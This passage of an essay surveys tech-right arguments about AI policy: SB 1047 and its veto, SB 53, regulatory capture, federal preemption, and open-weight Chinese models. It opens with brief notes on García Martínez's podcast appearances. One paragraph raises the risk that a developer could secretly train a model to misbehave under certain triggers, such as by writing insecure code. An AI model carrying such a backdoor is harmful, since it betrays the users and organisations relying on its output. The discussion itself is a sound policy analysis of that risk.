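He did join the e/acc episode, just after Forbes revealed Jezos's identity. The group discussed the movement, anonymity, the media and the role of journalism in society. These topics suited his interests, and he could sympathise with Jezos over the press without agreeing with him about AI.

His interview with Johnson, Moment of Zen's *Bryan Johnson on AI, (New) Religion, and God* (2024), dealt more directly with his doubts about transhumanism. Johnson is an entrepreneur who spends heavily on trying to slow his ageing and leads a movement called Don't Die. García Martínez and Torenberg discussed with him the spiritual beliefs behind the movement and the "inadequacy of human clock speed", meaning that people think slowly compared with machines. They also discussed long-termism, which gives great moral weight to future generations, and the idea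 that religions are death cults. García Martínez had been comparing political movements to religions at least since 2019, when Torenberg first interviewed him, and by 2024 he was a practising convert. The published summary does not record which of them defended religion.

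## His comments on AI policy and the arguments of the tech right

García Martínez has made no known public statement about SB 1047, federal AI rules, open weights or AI competition with China. The closest he has come is a conversation about AI and attention with Chris Hayes, a presenter on the left-leaning news channel MSNBC, which Torenberg, Romero and García Martínez's *Moment of Zen* rebroadcast on 2 August 2025. The two discussed "slop", the cheap AI-generated material that could swamp social media much as spam swamped email. They also discussed the gap between what holds people's attention and what they would choose to look at, and whether chatbots will replace apps and websites. Several of these subjects could become policy issues, but the published summary mentions no law and doesn't record who argued what.

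His 2017 column against the fine on Google and his alignment with Thiel, Musk and Andreessen are not enough to infer the rest of his views on AI policy, because those allies disagree with each other about AI. In August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, while Andreessen's firm, a16z, was campaigning against it.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations. The bill also covered a new version of such a model if a company spent more than $10 million training it further. A start-up that spent less than that adapting another company's model had no duties as a developer.

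Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would check compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could sue.

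California's state Senate passed SB-1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. But by July, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Wiener was comparing the two sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he had been willing to make significant changes. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, his August amendments removed a proposed state office for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9.

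The main objection from a16z and others concerned open weights. A company that publishes its weights loses control of them, and a stranger can remove the safeguards with a little extra training. If a court might blame the publisher for what the stranger does next, the publisher's lawyers will advise it not to publish. In its podcast episode *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, a16z urged the industry to pay attention to the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, argued that developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off.

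Li's worry had a fairly good answer, since the final bill required a shutdown only of copies the developer still controlled. Gandhi (2024) addressed the concern about small companies in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point*, written for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. Gandhi argued that the bill was about the most powerful models and that it was wrong to see it as a fight between innovation and slow government. Supporters added that the large developers had already promised to test their models, and that anyone who carelessly causes harm can already be sued.

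This reply is more convincing about start-ups than about open weights. Hardly any start-up can spend $100 million on training, but many build on models that richer companies give away, often Meta's in 2024. If the bill had frightened Meta into keeping its weights private, it would have hurt those start-ups even though it did not apply to them.

How much the bill would have hurt them depends on what courts would have considered unreasonable. It excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere, so developers would have faced fairly little legal risk in publishing a model that gave a bomb-maker no more help than a library could. It was meant to discourage the release of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. When nobody could judge a model's danger in advance, cautious lawyers might well have stopped some harmless releases. Nobody knows how many, because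 Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed from a16z's. MPR News (2024) quoted his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large system carried them out. He wanted rules for AI used in risky settings or for critical decisions. He had the industry in mind, pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California, but he had also just signed 17 other bills on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) noted his promise to work on better-informed safety rules.

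The governor thought the bill ignored dangerous small models, so his position offers accelerationists little comfort. Training cost is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows it before training starts. A rule about risky uses doesn't stop a criminal who downloads a model and ignores the rule. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

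He tried again with a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), a very critical essay on the industry, calls the law "very relaxed" because developers write their own standards and can change them. It also reports that Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without meeting even its own standards. The large laboratories stayed in California after SB 53 took effect, but the law is so mild that this is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done.

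### Regulatory capture

The tech right's other main argument against AI safety rules is that large companies want them. Andreessen made it in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", which Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) described as a 7,000-word manifesto attacking doomers. He compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists who thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers who could sell illegal drink at a high price. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open models.

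In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering.

Some safety rules could indeed help Anthropic. Suppose a law required companies building the most powerful models to submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and allowed the government to block training it considered too risky. A rich company can easily accommodate resident evaluators, but they may ruin a small one. Officials deciding whether to block training would need expert advice, and much of that expertise is in the companies they would be regulating. If computing became cheaper and the law's thresholds stayed the same, more small companies would come under it every year.

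In June 2026, according to Dispatches, Anthropic proposed a mechanism to enforce and monitor an optional pause or slowdown in AI development. This is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because a company trying to protect its lead would not normally offer to slow down. However, a pause that bound every company would also keep the leader in front. Critics would have a better case if they said a slowdown would help China, whose laboratories might not join it.

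The fight over SB 1047 doesn't fit the theory well either, since most of the large companies that the bill would supposedly have helped opposed it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records that OpenAI ended up opposing the bill, though its chief executive had spoken in favour of regulation in general. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after the amendments. Perhaps some of these companies would have liked a different law that suited them better. Investors in start-ups also have money at stake when they argue against rules, so an inquiry into motives would have to include Sacks and Andreessen.

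### State rules and federal rules

SB 1047 also raised the question of whether states should regulate AI at all, as Kohler (2024) observed in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Sacks and a16z think Congress should regulate it instead. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow, especially for a small company, and the strictest large state would in effect set the rules for everyone. They favor federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws.

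Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal money for broadband.

The argument for uniform rules is a good argument for passing a federal law. Preempting state laws without one would leave the companies with very few rules specific to AI. Wiener used this point in February 2026, when he suggested that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Anyone who objects only to the patchwork of state laws should be willing to consider that. Someone who rejects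 SB 53 as too strict is objecting to the rules themselves, and would presumably dislike them in a federal law too.

Some members of Congress have tried to write a federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft framework around the beginning of June 2026, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies covered in its podcast episode *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay*.

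### Open weights and China

Andreessen's 2023 essay contained two demands that are difficult to satisfy together. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open models, and he wanted American and Western AI to dominate the world, eventually including China. But Chinese engineers can download an open model as soon as Americans can, then study it and train it further.

The contradiction mattered less while the leading open models were American. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model about as good as the leading American ones, and share prices in the United States fell sharply. Other Chinese companies followed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI says that developers around the world adopted Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish some of its best.

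The firm a16z now presents this as a reason for the United States to publish more. It reports that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, that open Chinese models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025, and that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times by January 2026. The trend is real, but the last two figures make it look larger than it is. The 30% figure comes from a study with OpenRouter, a service through which developers switch between models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Downloads also exceed users, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly.

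American companies have noticed. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service. The usual objection is that Chinese models are a security risk.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers doesn't have to send any data to China. The danger is that the developer may have trained the model to behave badly in certain circumstances, perhaps by writing insecure code, and nobody can reliably find such a flaw by inspecting the model's weights. That risk could justify keeping Chinese models out of power stations. But it applies to any model whose training the user can't check, including American ones, so the case against Chinese models also depends on distrust of the Chinese government.

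Here the tech right's two commitments lead to different policies. Someone who believes that people should be free to download, run and modify any model should defend an American start-up's right to use Qwen, while someone who mainly wants the United States to win should welcome restrictions on it. Building better American open models avoids this choice only partly and for a while. An American company that publishes a model no better than Qwen gives China little it doesn't already have. But to win back developers who use Qwen, the company will probably have to publish something better, which Chinese laboratories can then use too.

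Supporters of release can reply that influence is worth the loss. A column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the long-term winners in past technological revolutions were those who set the standards, and that China is trying to do this by presenting open models as a global public good. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, finds it paradoxical that a closed society is spreading open models while the United States mostly sells closed, more expensive ones. If foreign companies build on American models, they may come to rely on American tools and engineers. This is a reasonable commercial bet, but it doesn't address the fear that a published model could help a terrorist, since the model would be just as useful to him whichever country it came from.

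Part of the argument against SB 1047 was that if liability discouraged American companies from publishing models, developers might turn to Chinese ones, which California could not control at their source. The prediction was sensible, but American companies turned to Chinese models even though the bill was vetoed, so regulation can't have been the main cause. Companies chose them because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

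### How the camp divided

The December 2025 order exposed a split on the American right between Silicon Valley Republicans and the populists of Trump's movement. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Kraus discussed both the order and the split on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrust large technology companies and wanted conservative states to remain free to protect workers and children. Sacks has blamed effective altruists for some of this hostility, accusing Humans First, an AI safety group, of serving their campaign to turn conservatives against the industry. Effective altruists do fund such campaigns, but Bannon and Hawley were attacking technology companies long before AI safety became a popular cause.

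The administration also decided that December to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Sacks has argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Those who think the two countries are in a race object that the United States is selling its competitor the hardware it needs to compete. Both sides want American dominance, so that goal alone doesn't settle whether to sell the chips.

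By March 2026, according to Dispatches, Trump had begun to favour some regulation in response to public concern about child safety and electricity prices, while still trying to override the states. His government had also begun a fight with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. On 27 February the administration declared the company a supply-chain threat and barred it from government contracts. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a former Uber executive at the Defense Department, had been shocked to learn how much the military relied on Anthropic. Someone who wants the state to leave AI companies alone ought to have been uneasy about the government's treatment of Anthropic, even if he thought the company was full of doomers. Musk offered the department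 his "patriotic" support and soon had a deal for it to use his company's model, Grok, on classified systems.

In June, six months after he tried to stop the states from regulating AI, Trump signed an order on advanced AI in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models before release, and specified that this was not a licensing system. An accelerationist could accept the voluntary arrangement more easily than SB 1047, which would have allowed California's attorney general to sue.

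Musk is harder to place than Sacks. He signed the 2023 pause letter and supported SB 1047. But he also started his own AI company in 2023, so his support for a slowdown has not meant slowing down alone.
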